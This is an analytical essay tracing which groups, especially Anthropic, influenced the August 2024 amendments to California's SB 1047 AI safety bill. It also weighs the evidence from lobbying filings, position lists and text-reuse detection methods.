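Some were worried about the general problem. At the June hearing, the representative of a San Diego weather-forecasting company told members that small firms "customize and improve" the software they get from large ones, and feared that rules for the largest models would end up affecting them, but admitted that the bill wouldn't cover the company's own model. In its letter, Y Combinator called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary and said the shutdown rule might ban open-source AI. Neither asked for a cost threshold for fine-tuning in the passages that the official papers preserve. Answer.AI, a small research lab, appears in the July list as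 opposed unless amended, but the analysis doesn't describe the amendments the lab wanted.

Meta had more at stake than most, because it released its Llama models for others to modify. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company was worried about open-source innovation, but he also called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". That suggests he hadn't sent Wiener a list of edits. And if academics had asked for the threshold, it is odd that Wald dismissed the amendments as doing little for "academic institutions and open-source communities". But he spoke for only one institute, and academics could have won the threshold and still been unhappy about the rest.

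The arithmetic supports part of Calvin's explanation. Encode Justice put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at $100 million or more. At that price, fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's other threshold, would cost at least $30 million. The new $10 million cost test would therefore have exempted almost nobody at first. It would have started to matter once computing prices fell to about a third of that level, or if the Government Operations Agency lowered the computing threshold. In effect, it offered protection against future rules, which is what nervous open-source developers would want.

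Calvin described another amendment that Anthropic had not requested. The August text made clear that people who fine-tune an open model would take on a developer's duties only if they did the full threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. People who download an open model often can't tell how much fine-tuning others have already done on it, so someone who builds on open models is a more plausible source for this change than a company that keeps its models closed.

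Anthropic remains the most likely source of the $10 million figure. No earlier version of the bill had a separate cost test for fine-tuning, and the company's letter is the earliest document in the file with that number. But the figure is exactly a tenth of the bill's $100 million threshold, so another drafter could have arrived at it independently. In the most plausible account, the figure came from Anthropic, the permanence came from people worried about open-source AI, and Wiener or his sponsors combined the two.

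### Who objected to perjury

The penalty of perjury had been in the bill since February, so opponents had more than five months to object before Anthropic wrote. The California Chamber of Commerce appears to have done so, warning of "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability" in a letter for its coalition. Floor staff still quoted this complaint in their late August analysis, after lawmakers had removed the perjury clause, so the letter was older than the analysis. In the letter, the Chamber also welcomed recent changes for the open-source community, most likely those of June 5. It therefore probably objected before Anthropic, though others may have objected even earlier.

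The concession also gave up little. Calvin pointed out that the new statements of compliance would "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency", so a developer that lied to the state could still be in legal trouble. Anthropic had listed perjury among its minor requests and called it inessential to the bill's goals. An author needs little persuasion to give up something like this, particularly if it means opponents can no longer use a frightening word in their letters. Anthropic's success on perjury is therefore much weaker evidence of influence than the change to penalties.

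### Letters that came too late

Eight California members of the US House, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on August 15 urging him to veto the bill. The Appropriations Committee passed it with the amendments that same day. The members pointed out in a follow-up letter to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, that they had sent their first letter before the committee acted (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). That left a few hours at most, which is too little time to negotiate and draft a new penalty scheme, a new Board and binding rules for auditors, so the August 15 letter can't explain those amendments.

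The members may have spoken to Wiener privately before then, and Lofgren did write to him, in a letter dated August 7 that the House Science Committee Democrats also published. Khanna issued a statement on August 13. Lofgren's letter passes the timing test by eight days, but it came two weeks after Anthropic's, so it would have added to existing pressure.

Even the date on a letter needs checking. The follow-up letter is dated August 19 and thanks Wiener and the Assembly for improvements made "yesterday". But August 18 was a Sunday, and the committee had met on Thursday, August 15. The members probably wrote most of the letter on August 16 and forgot to change the word. The three-day gap makes no difference here, but a similar one could obscure which came first if a letter and an amendment were a day apart.

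A letter may have nothing to do with the change that follows it. Around August 15, Wald complained that the amendments neglected academic institutions. On August 19 the House members wrote to the Speaker. On August 22 a new version of the bill reserved the Speaker's two seats on the Board for academics. But Wald's statement did not mention Board seats, and the members objected to the "underlying construct of the bill", which changing two appointments would hardly have fixed.

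### Who gave credit and who took it

Wiener was open about Anthropic's part. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes his statement that "we accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed". He added that the amendments did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that he had addressed the core concerns of the company "and many others in the industry".

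This first-hand evidence from the person who controlled most of the amendments makes it very hard to argue that the letter had no effect. But Wiener had good reasons to share the credit. He still needed votes in the Assembly and a signature from a governor who was wary of harming the AI industry. An AI company that had got much of what it wanted would be a useful ally, and naming Anthropic publicly made it awkward for the company to stay opposed. He could also contrast Anthropic with opponents whose approach, as he put it to Lawfare, was "get off my lawn". These motives don't show that he invented Anthropic's role, but he might have named the company even for changes that several others had requested.

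The sponsors' accounts differ. In his overview, Calvin mentioned talks with industry, academics and open-source developers but named no company. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, from the nonprofit linked to his Action Fund, said Wiener had proposed the amendments in response to "various stakeholders, including Anthropic". A sponsor defending the bill to the public would rather describe a broad consultation than a deal with one of the firms it would regulate. The newsletter's mention of Anthropic is slightly more convincing than Wiener's because the Center had less to gain from it.

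Anthropic made a modest claim when it told Newsom that "many of our amendments were adopted while many others were not". The sentence reports only a match between Anthropic's list and the bill, though the word "adopted" suggests cause and effect. Anthropic had reason to seem constructive without seeming to have captured the bill, and this wording achieved both. It also wrote that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its backers had underestimated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". By that account, the backers had been responding to a much wider group of critics than Anthropic alone.

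Anthropic later viewed the result less favorably. When it endorsed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in 2025, it contrasted that bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" SB 1047. Anthropic had a reason to criticize the old bill while promoting the new one, but a company usually speaks better of a text it thinks it successfully rewrote.

### Other ways attribution fails

A requested change may have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose the budget, the Chamber and Anthropic would each have been enough to remove the Division. If any one of them had been absent, the Division would still have been removed, so T₀ equals T and none of them had any influence in the strict sense, although together they caused the change. The usual solution is to ask about the group instead. "Companies and their trade associations got rid of the Division" is easier to defend than "Anthropic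 got rid of the Division" because it doesn't require separating their effects. But the budget could still explain the removal, and the group's influence doesn't explain the tougher audit rules, which Anthropic disliked, in the same set of amendments.

An organisation may also ask for a change because it expects one. Once the Privacy Committee had published Wiener's promises, any lobbyist could request that CalCompute move to the universities and report a success to clients in August. A possible example is a request from the nonprofit Q8 Empowering Change, summarised in the Judiciary Committee's analysis, that CalCompute be publicly owned and serve California's public universities. The analysis gives no date for Q8's letter. If Q8 wrote before June 18, it may have helped bring about the promise, but if it wrote afterwards, it was asking for something close to what Wiener had already agreed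 to do.

Organisations often open by asking for more than they would accept, which makes their success rate look too low. Anthropic may have done this. It had promised to support the bill only if lawmakers made all fifteen changes it requested, but once they had fully made five, it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It never endorsed the bill, so it may have wanted all fifteen changes, but it could evidently accept many fewer.

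Many important conversations leave no written record. At the June hearing, a lobbyist for California Life Sciences thanked Wiener's staff for discussions about an exemption for the industry, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's representative thanked Wiener for a conversation. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position on the bill but would "continue to work with Senator Wiener and others". The July list includes Google as opposed unless amended but doesn't identify the amendments it sought, and lobbying reports would show its spending more readily than its requests. Newsom's office told the Los Angeles Times that it does not typically comment on pending legislation. If the governor's staff told Wiener which provisions would draw a veto, that advice may have influenced the bill more than any of the letters.

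Fear of opposition can keep a provision out of a bill. Wiener told the June hearing that developers would not need government permission to build or release a model. Some academics had proposed licences the year before, so he could have required them. He may have left them out because he expected the companies to fight, which would count as influence, or because he thought licensing was a bad idea. Researchers can't tell which by comparing printed versions of the bill, since licences were never in the text.

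Finally, an opponent may not care about the bill's wording at all. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (August 22, 2024) asked the governor for a veto and proposed no changes to the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed it, KQED reported. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Nathan Calvin on California’s AI bill SB 1047*, Calvin complained that the opposition was less about the bill's details than about preventing regulation from going any further. He was describing his adversaries, so his claim should be discounted somewhat, but the letters to Newsom support it. Someone who only compared requests with amendments would conclude that these opponents achieved nothing, even though they got the veto they wanted.

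When he vetoed the bill, Newsom raised an objection about high-risk settings that closely resembles an earlier complaint from the California Chamber's coalition, that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". This resemblance does not prove that the coalition persuaded Newsom, just as the match between Anthropic's requests and the August text does not prove that Anthropic persuaded Wiener.

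### The best case for crediting Anthropic

People who credit Anthropic can reply that these alternatives explain each match separately, but the company got a whole set of them within about three weeks. If each of its 15 requests had a 50 percent chance of being met at least partly without the letter, the chance that at least 11 would be met is only about 6 percent.

That calculation wrongly treats the 15 requests as independent. Once lawmakers abolished the Division, developers could no longer file their protocols with it, so publishing them was a natural substitute. The Division also could no longer propose jury instructions about reasonable care, so the factors had to go somewhere else. If those two requests and the abolition of the Division count as one decision, there are 13 decisions, at least 9 of which favored the company, and the chance rises to about 13 percent. The 50 percent chance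 assigned to each request is also a guess, since a company that understood Sacramento would include some requests because they were likely to succeed.

The specific matches are more persuasive than the number of them. Anthropic had suggested that developers keep a copy of their protocols for five years. The August text also used five years, counted from when a model was no longer available. The bill's existing record-keeping rules, on cloud customers and on whistleblower complaints, both required seven years, and a drafter working without outside advice would probably have copied that. Five years is common enough in other laws that the match isn't conclusive, but of the small details, it would be the most surprising if nobody had consulted the letter.

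The deletion of the pricing rules is the best of the larger examples. The rules disappeared after Anthropic asked for their removal, although Wiener, the bill's author, had promoted them at the June hearing as a way to give startups "a shot" at computing power. The Latino Community Foundation, which supported the bill, had praised its call for fair and transparent pricing. The Appropriations staff attached no cost to the rules, so nobody needed to cut them to save money. Calvin wrote that lawmakers removed them after feedback from "startups and larger companies". Yet Y Combinator's letter for the startups opposed the bill but praised the "language within the bill designed to curb noncompetitive activity", apparently a reference to these rules.

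Large cloud companies also stood to gain from that deletion, and Google was asking for amendments that the public record doesn't describe. There is therefore some doubt about whether Anthropic was the decisive influence, but very little doubt that a large company was. The case for Anthropic's influence is strongest on pricing, early penalties and details such as the five years. It is much weaker on the Division and perjury, where other people had already complained and Wiener had little reason to resist.

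## What lobbying filings and position lists record

Several companies that cared about SB 1047, including Google and Microsoft, never published a list of requests, but California requires companies to report their lobbying every quarter on forms signed under penalty of perjury. These reports are good evidence that an organisation lobbied on a bill and fair evidence of when it started. They are poor evidence of how hard it lobbied, and they contain almost nothing about what it wanted or whether it succeeded.

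### California's quarterly forms

An organisation that pays lobbyists, known as a lobbyist employer, files Form 635. A lobbying firm, which works for outside clients, files Form 625. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), the state's guide for filers, has completed examples of both. In one, an imaginary trade group called the California Care Providers' Association lists five bills and a regulation on Form 635, and then its spending for the quarter:

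| Line | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-house lobbyists | Pay and expenses of the group's own lobbyists | $62,021.04 |
| Lobbying firms | Fees and expenses, firm by firm | $9,000.00 |
| Activity expenses | Meals, receptions and other benefits for officials and their families | $12,616.80 |
| Other payments | Overhead, payments to coalitions, and other spending to influence the state | $32,919.12 |
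| Total | | $116,556.96 |

Later pages itemize some of these figures, down to a $23.19 breakfast for a state senator. But the form has no field for the group's position on any of the five bills, the changes it wanted, or the amount it spent on each bill.

Form 625 sorts a firm's income by client. In the manual's example, the association pays a firm $9,000 to lobby on three bills, including AB 268, and a company called Evercare pays the same firm $10,000 to lobby on AB 268 and one other bill. The form doesn't show whether the two clients want the same thing from AB 268 or opposite things. The association's own report lists two bills that the firm's report doesn't list for it, so its in-house lobbyists presumably handled those. The $9,000 appears on both reports, so adding up employers' and firms' reports counts it twice.

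Filers may list only bills that they "actively lobbied", meaning that someone acting for them communicated directly with an official to influence the bill, or that they instructed someone to do so. Following a bill's progress doesn't count. A listing is therefore decent evidence of contact, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that there was none. The Fair Political Practices Commission counts only direct communication with officials when deciding who qualifies as a lobbyist, so an expert who drafts amendments for a colleague to deliver may not qualify. Small first-time filers report only on paper, so a search of the electronic records will miss them.

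The dollar figures often depend on estimates, though they look exact. Filers must divide the salary of anyone who splits their time between lobbying and other work. In a sample memo in the manual, an employer assigns 75 percent of a lobbyist's pay to lobbying because last year's timesheets showed that share. Filers keep these calculations in their own records and don't publish them.

### How much companies spent on SB 1047

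Organisations spent a record $168 million, nearly, lobbying California officials from July to September 2024, according to CalMatters (2024). Google spent the most. LAist put its total at $10.7 million, up from an average of about $261,000 a quarter over the previous two quarters. Nearly $10 million of that total went to two groups that ran advertisements against proposals to make technology companies help pay for journalism. The remaining $700,000 or so was still far more than Google usually spent in a quarter. Google also opposed SB 1047 unless it was amended, so some of the increase may have gone on that bill, but the total doesn't show how much.

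Other companies' filings have the same problem on a smaller scale. California Target Book, a reference service on the state's politics, groups filings by the bill numbers in them. The table below uses those listings and LAist's total for Meta. The last column divides each payment equally among the matters listed with it, only to give a rough sense of the amounts.

| Payment | Quarter of 2024 | Amount | Listed besides SB 1047 | SB 1047's equal share |
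|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, all state lobbying | July–September | Nearly $366,000 | 29 bills and a set of regulations | About $11,800 |
| Meta to Public Policy Advocates | July–September | $31,250 | 1 bill and a set of regulations | About $10,400 |
| Amazon to four firms | July–September | $192,429 | 5 to 19 matters per firm | About $20,500 |
| IBM to Kahn, Soares & Conway | April–June | $14,000 | 3 bills and AI legislation in general | $2,800 |
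| IBM to Kahn, Soares & Conway | July–September | $28,000 | 2 bills | About $9,300 |
| Chamber of Progress to Brownstein | April–June | $15,000 | 9 bills | $1,500 |
| Chamber of Progress to Brownstein | July–September | $45,000 | 9 bills | $4,500 |

Meta could have spent anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $366,000, its total for the quarter, on lobbying over SB 1047 that summer, depending on how its lobbyists divided their time between that bill and the 29 others on its list. The lower end seems more likely, because the list also included bills on social media and children, which affected Meta's main business directly. The report from Public Policy Advocates limits the possible spending on that firm's work on the bill to $31,250, but it doesn't limit the spending on work by Meta's own staff.

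Amazon's range is even wider. It spent more than $918,000 on state lobbying that quarter, according to LAist, and at least four of its outside firms named SB 1047. The bill might have accounted for only a few meetings or for most of the company's lobbying that summer.

A group that listed only SB 1047 would have no such range, since its whole total would have gone on that bill. The bill's three sponsors may have come closer to listing it alone than the companies did. None of them is among the employers that listed SB 892, SB 976 or AB 1008, three other technology bills on which many of SB 1047's corporate critics were active. That suggests a narrower agenda but doesn't show what the sponsors spent. Advocacy groups could have long lists too. TechEquity, a Bay Area nonprofit that favours stricter rules for the technology industry, reported lobbying on 43 measures that summer, including SB 1047.

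Changes in fees are no better as a measure of effort. The Chamber of Progress's reported payments to Brownstein tripled as the fight over SB 1047 intensified. The $15,000 it paid in the spring was its first payment to the firm that session, and a retainer of $15,000 a month that began in June would produce the same figures. IBM's payments to its firm doubled that summer, but the extra $14,000 could have been a late payment, because firms report fees in the quarter they receive them. IBM paid the firm $95,000 over the seven quarters from January 2023, an average of about $13,600 a quarter. Amazon paid one of its firms, Pinnacle Advocacy, the same $34,500 in both quarters.

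Totals drawn from these records can also be wrong. California Target Book's page for AB 1008 lists IBM's spring payment twice, with the same filing number and running total. Counting both would make IBM's spending look flat between spring and summer. Capitol Weekly, which adds up the state's lobbying data every quarter, warns that later amendments can change the totals and that badly formatted entries can cause miscounts.

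### Who lobbied, and when

The lists of bills in lobbying filings are more useful than the spending figures. Microsoft said publicly that it had taken no position on SB 1047, but its lobbying report for July to September 2024, reproduced in California Target Book's *SB 892*, lists the bill among 15 that the company actively lobbied. Both can be true, because a company can ask for changes to a bill without supporting or opposing it. If the report is accurate, someone acting for Microsoft tried to influence SB 1047 during those months, and a researcher who relied on public positions would have left the company out.

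Some filers also name the officials they lobbied. In the spring, IBM's firm reported lobbying the Legislature on SB 1047 and the governor's office on AI legislation in general. In the summer, it reported lobbying the governor's office on SB 1047 specifically. IBM was evidently trying to influence the bill beyond the Legislature, and most of the public record doesn't cover that lobbying.

Comparing quarterly filings shows when organisations started and stopped listing a bill. Snap listed SB 1047 from January to March but not in the next two quarters. RELX, a publishing and data company, and TechEquity added it only in the summer. Their filings are therefore little evidence that either influenced the June amendments, though either may have worked through a coalition or had contacts too minor to report.

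A bill's first appearance in a filer's reports is better evidence than its last, because filers reuse old lists, although the state's manual tells them to leave out bills that died before the quarter began. TechEquity's report for January to March 2025 still listed the same 43 measures, including SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in September 2024. It also repeated an earlier error, listing one bill twice. Ballard Partners, one of Amazon's lobbying firms, likewise repeated its list unchanged for the last quarter of 2024.

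Even an accurate first appearance in the filings dates the start of lobbying only to within a three-month period. The third quarter of 2024 included Anthropic's July letter, the August amendments, the final votes and the veto. A company that suggested edits to Wiener in July would have made the same entry as one that first contacted Newsom in late September. Filers had until October 31 to report on that quarter, so when the Assembly voted in August, the latest public reports covered lobbying only through June.

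Bill numbers are also an unreliable guide to what an organisation lobbied on, because legislators can replace a bill's entire text and keep its number. In 2023, the organisations that listed AB 1008 included SeaWorld, wind-power companies and a group of desert estate agents, who were concerned about the western Joshua tree. A year later they included IBM, Amazon's lobbying firms and the news and data company Thomson Reuters. A change of text probably also explains why doctors and psychologists reported lobbying on SB 294 in 2024, months after Wiener had introduced it as an outline for AI safety law. The reports don't give the legislative session either, so a search for "SB 1047" can find lobbying on an unrelated bill from an earlier session.

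The California Land Title Association, an insurance trade group, voluntarily sorted the bills in its reports by position, while the other filings here list only bill numbers. It opposed SB 1047 in both the spring and the summer. On AB 1008 it went from opposed to neutral, which would be a good reason to examine the amendments made in between.

### Federal reports and other states

In the federal quarterly report, the LD-2, filers name the lobbyists involved and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, and describe the issues in their own words. They give a single spending figure for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. For example, a third-quarter report from 2024 in the U.S. Senate (2024) database lists total expenses of $230,000. ProPublica, whose database tracks federal lobbying, cautions that this makes it hard to work out the cost of any particular engagement, and that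 some organisations wrongly include money they spent lobbying state governments.

Federal totals are often the easiest lobbying figures to find for AI companies. Axios (2024) reported that Anthropic's federal lobbying rose from $150,000 in the second quarter of 2024 to $220,000 in the third, while OpenAI's fell from $460,000 to $430,000. Federal reports are supposed to cover only federal lobbying, so unless Anthropic made the mistake ProPublica describes, none of the money it reported was spent on lobbying in Sacramento, including its letters on SB 1047.

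A few states require some of the information that California leaves out. Wisconsin makes organisations estimate the share of their lobbying time spent on each bill that took up a substantial part of it. Iowa's lobbyists declare whether a client is for a bill, against it or undecided. Wisconsin's rule would have greatly narrowed the range for Meta, and Iowa's might have shown Microsoft as undecided. But "against" could describe both a company that wanted a single clause deleted and one that wanted the whole bill defeated.

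Better databases have made it easier to find every report that mentions a bill, but they can't add details that the state never collected. In 2025, Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* had the same limits as any study of SB 1047. It found that the trade groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet had each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in the first half of the year. Those totals covered many bills, and the reports for the summer, when lobbying on the two chatbot bills was probably heaviest, were not yet public.

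The same caution applies to the larger totals published since then. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put federal lobbying firms' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. Because the LD-2 doesn't break down amounts by issue, any such figure depends on how the analyst treats a client that lobbied on both AI and taxes.

Filings can still help check claims about later laws. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025. State legislators had passed the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI bill, the month before. Anthropic's registered lobbyists are therefore an unlikely source for the text that passed in June, but they could have influenced the later changes.

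### The lists of supporters and opponents

Committee and floor analyses do record positions. The Senate floor analysis of August 28, 2024, lists SB 1047's supporters and opponents separately. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears on either list, and the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce appears on both.

Anthropic is missing from the Senate's final record of who had taken a side, even though Wiener publicly credited the company with several amendments. Its absence shows how a conditional position can go unrecorded. In July, Anthropic (2024) had taken a "support if amended" position. Lawmakers then made only some of the changes, so staff couldn't fairly list it as a supporter, and it had never formally opposed the bill. Its next letter, on August 21, might have settled the matter, but Anthropic sent it to the governor and put only the bill's number and author in the subject line.

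OpenAI's absence is harder to explain. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* named OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that spoke out strongly against the bill. Staff compile the lists mainly from letters they receive, so a company that makes its case to the bill's author or to reporters can be left out. That may be why OpenAI is missing, but the analysis gives no reason.

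The Los Angeles chamber may have changed its mind and stayed on the old list, a coalition may have added its name without checking, or one entry may be a clerical error. A computer tally of positions would count the chamber once on each side, and only the chamber's own letters could show which was right.

A count of names partly measures how well each side recruits, so it can mislead even when every entry is correct. Pluribus News reported that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis, and more than 150 organisations and individuals came out against the bill. But many of them had signed the same letters. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), for example, was a single document on behalf of a long list of organisations. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told Pluribus News that venture capital firms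 had mobilised a network of AI companies, producing opposition out of proportion to public opinion.

The lists also don't show changes in what opponents wanted. In June, the California Chamber of Commerce criticised particular provisions in detail. By August 23, it was telling members that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. Both letters would be listed as "opposition", although only the first left legislators room to negotiate.

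### What research has learned from the filings

Researchers have linked lobbying records to thousands of bills to look for patterns that a single case can't show. One such study, by Grasse and Heidbreder, found an association in Wisconsin between lobbying and what happened to bills, though it was weaker for issues that attracted more public attention. If that holds elsewhere, lobbying should have mattered less for SB 1047, which was in the national news by August, than for an obscure bill. But an association across many bills can't show who changed a particular clause in one of them, and lobbyists may prefer to work on bills that already have a good chance of passing.

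Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, tried to detect lobbying from the text of bills alone. They took about 54,000 US congressional bills that appeared in federal lobbying reports and roughly 48,500 that didn't, trained several kinds of program on most of them, and tested the programs on the rest. One of the simplest, based on how often words and short phrases occurred, classified 78 percent correctly. When they compared only bills that lobbyists had reported at least 50 times with bills that nobody had reported, the figure rose to 89 percent.

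Slobozhan and colleagues assumed that lobbying changes the wording of bills in recognisable ways. Their results don't establish this, because lobbyists also choose which bills to work on. In the study's data, lobbyists had reported work on 6,943 of 10,307 health bills but only 414 of 4,348 commemorations. Based on the study's counts, someone who guessed from the subject alone whether lobbyists had worked on a bill would have been right about 63 percent of the time. The most useful words for the program included the names of several members of Congress, probably because their bills attracted more lobbying. The program could therefore have done well by recognising the kinds of bills that interest lobbyists, even if lobbyists had not changed the wording of any bill.

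Slobozhan and colleagues also ran a model on bills with no reported lobbying. For recent years, it gave almost half of them at least a 50% chance of having been lobbied. One of the 25 highest scores went to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill on automated decision-making. They suggest that such predictions could help find undisclosed lobbying, but acknowledge that some reports may have been filed late. The predictions would add nothing for SB 1047, because there was never any doubt that it was lobbied.

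A lobbying filing is little help in tracing who shaped a bill's text without a record of the changes the filer wanted. In the spring and summer of 2024, Meta listed two California bills, SB 1047 and AB 3172, in its lobbying reports, but only by number. AB 3172 would have fined social media companies for harming children. The Senate Appropriations Committee lowered the fines and made violations harder to prove. Pluribus News knew what Meta had recommended, so it could report that these changes closely followed the company's recommendations. Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, said the amendments had completely changed its intent, and dropped it. Nobody has published a list of the changes Meta wanted to SB 1047.

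## Finding copied and paraphrased wording by computer

Anthropic's July letter made fifteen requests, few enough for one careful reader to check against SB 1047. Checking every letter, model law and earlier bill that might have supplied some of the wording would take years. A computer can do it in hours by searching for text reuse, which is wording in one document that also appears, exactly or nearly, in an earlier one. These searches are very good at finding long copied passages, but they often miss short requests that a drafter has reworded. Much of what Anthropic got in August came from requests of that kind.

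### From billions of pairs to a short list

Edit distance counts every difference between two texts. It works well on successive versions of one bill but is a poor way to search for borrowing, because two bills may share a single clause and nothing else. Most researchers follow a procedure like that of Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, who looked for the origins of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law. They collected 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills introduced in Congress in 2009 and 2010 and split them into sections, because federal drafting rules call for one proposal per section. This gave them 119,704 different sections and about 7.2 billion pairs to compare.

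To avoid comparing every pair of sections, they indexed every run of ten words that occurred more than once. They dropped runs that occurred more than 100 times, which were probably standard legal language. They then kept only pairs of sections with at least five runs in common, which requires an overlap of at least 14 words. About 1.6 million pairs remained, and the whole search took roughly an hour on a cluster of old servers.

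The next step is to align each pair of passages to find where they match. A global alignment runs from the first word to the last and counts every difference against the match. Wilkerson and colleagues chose local alignment, which finds the best-matching stretch and ignores the rest. In one example, a failed Senate bill and the final Act both contained a rule giving nursing mothers breaks at work to express milk. A reader would recognise the same rule in both, though the matching stretch covered only 59 percent of one section and 55 percent of the other.

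Many of the remaining matches are boilerplate. Bills set up commissions, require reports and authorise spending in nearly the same words, whoever drafts them. Wilkerson and colleagues trained a program to recognise such passages and removed them. They also removed pairs that contained none of "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", because 99.7 percent of the genuine matches in their hand-checked sample contained at least one of these. Removing boilerplate can discard important text. Wilkerson and colleagues count whistleblower protections as boilerplate, but one of Anthropic's six main requests on SB 1047 concerned the scope of those protections.

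Finally, someone has to read the matches. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, which fellows of a data science programme built to trace state bills, leaves this to its users. A search engine picks the 100 documents most similar to a given bill, then the tool aligns them with the bill and shows the user the matching passages side by side.

### Scoring one of Anthropic's requests by hand

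Both projects used the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which its two inventors published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences. Let H(i, j) be the best score of any alignment that ends at word i of the first text and word j of the second. With DSSG's scores, it is the largest of four numbers:

- 0, which starts a new alignment
- H(i−1, j−1), plus 2 if the two words match or minus 1 if they differ
- H(i−1, j) − 1, which skips a word of the first text
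- H(i, j−1) − 1, which skips a word of the second text

The zero makes the alignment local, because the program discards the earlier words and starts again once mismatches have cancelled the points from earlier matches. The highest number anywhere in the table is the pair's score.

Anthropic wanted developers to publish a redacted protocol and "retain a copy for five years". The clause in the California Legislature's enrolled bill begins "Retain an unredacted copy of the safety and security protocol". It then has 17 words on how long the model stays available, followed by "plus five years". The table below has the request down the side and the clause across the top, with dots replacing 23 words.

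| | retain | an | unredacted | copy | … | plus | five | years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| retain | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| for | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Matching "retain" adds 2 points, but the score falls back to 0 because "a" and "an" differ and the request has no match for "unredacted". Matching "copy" then adds 2 more. The word "for" matches twice in the missing columns, but each time the score returns to 0 before "plus". The best alignment is therefore just "five years", which scores 4. Joining all the matching words into one alignment would give −15, because there are 23 unmatched words between "copy" and "five".

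DSSG found "a decent set of matches" using only scores above 100, which require at least 50 matching words. Anthropic's six words would have scored 12 even if the drafter had copied them exactly.

Wilkerson and colleagues compared characters instead of words and charged less for long gaps. A matching character earned 2 points and a mismatch cost 1. Starting a gap cost 5 points, plus half a point for each character in it. This requires two extra tables to keep track of open gaps:

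- E(i, j) is the larger of E(i, j−1) − 0.5 and H(i, j−1) − 5.5
- F(i, j) is the larger of F(i−1, j) − 0.5 and H(i−1, j) − 5.5

H(i, j) is the largest of 0, E(i, j), F(i, j) and the score for matching the two characters. Under this system, inserting one long phrase into a borrowed sentence lowers the match's score less than making many small insertions. This wouldn't have helped here, because Anthropic's request has 28 characters including spaces, so even a perfect copy would have scored 56, well below the cutoff of 1,046. The two passages would not have reached this stage anyway, since they have no run of ten words in common.

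Important matches in SB 1047 often score no higher than trivial ones, which makes their low scores a bigger problem. The next table applies DSSG's scores to several phrases from the enrolled bill, counting only the words described.

| Phrase in the bill | Also found in | Score | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| "five years" | Anthropic's letter | 4 | Lawmakers met the request, and the number is a real clue |
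| "contractor or subcontractor of the developer" | Anthropic's letter | 12 | Anthropic was asking for rules on contractors to go |
| "in determining whether the developer exercised reasonable care" | Anthropic's letter | 16 | Mostly a stock phrase from negligence law |
| "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100" | Biden's executive order | 18 | Someone copied the order |
| A 20-word formula ending in "plus five years" | Another clause of the same bill | 40 | The drafter reused a phrase |

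The five-year period is a clue because the bill's older record-keeping rules used seven years, but it has the lowest score in the table. The highest score is for wording in the protocol clause that the drafter reused for test results, as the text on CalMatters' page confirms. The contractor phrase scores three times as high as "five years", even though it comes from the official summary at the front of the bill and Anthropic had quoted part of it to object to it.

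Alignment also can't detect a successful request to delete text. Two of the five requests that lawmakers met in full, on uniform pricing and perjury, asked them to remove wording, so the August text has nothing left to match against the letter. A separate step could compare the July and August versions and look up the section numbers in the letter, which does name the pricing section.

### Large searches for copied bills

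The method works much better when the copied passages are long. Wilkerson and colleagues found that 312 of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the matching House bills and 22 percent of the matching Senate bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act. This overlap would not have been visible from the votes or the names on the final bill.

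To test their scores first, they had drawn 3,400 alignments at random from the stronger half of those involving the final Act, and three people judged whether each pair proposed the same policy. About 16 percent did. After the boilerplate filter, the program found 97.3 percent of these shared ideas (its recall), but only 65 percent of the pairs it flagged shared an idea (its precision). Its overall accuracy was 92 percent, but a program that answered "no" every time would have been right about 84 percent of the time.

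Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the filter had missed, so Wilkerson and colleagues labelled thousands more examples before the main analysis. The 65 percent figure describes the program before this improvement. The recall figure covers only pairs that had already passed the search for ten-word runs, so it leaves out any policy that reappeared in completely new words.

Journalists and political scientists have used similar programs to look for model legislation, bills that interest groups write for legislators to introduce in many states. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) compared more than 500,000 state bills with about 2,400 model texts. It reported 14,137 cases of text reused from model legislation and 45,405 of text reused from one bill to another.

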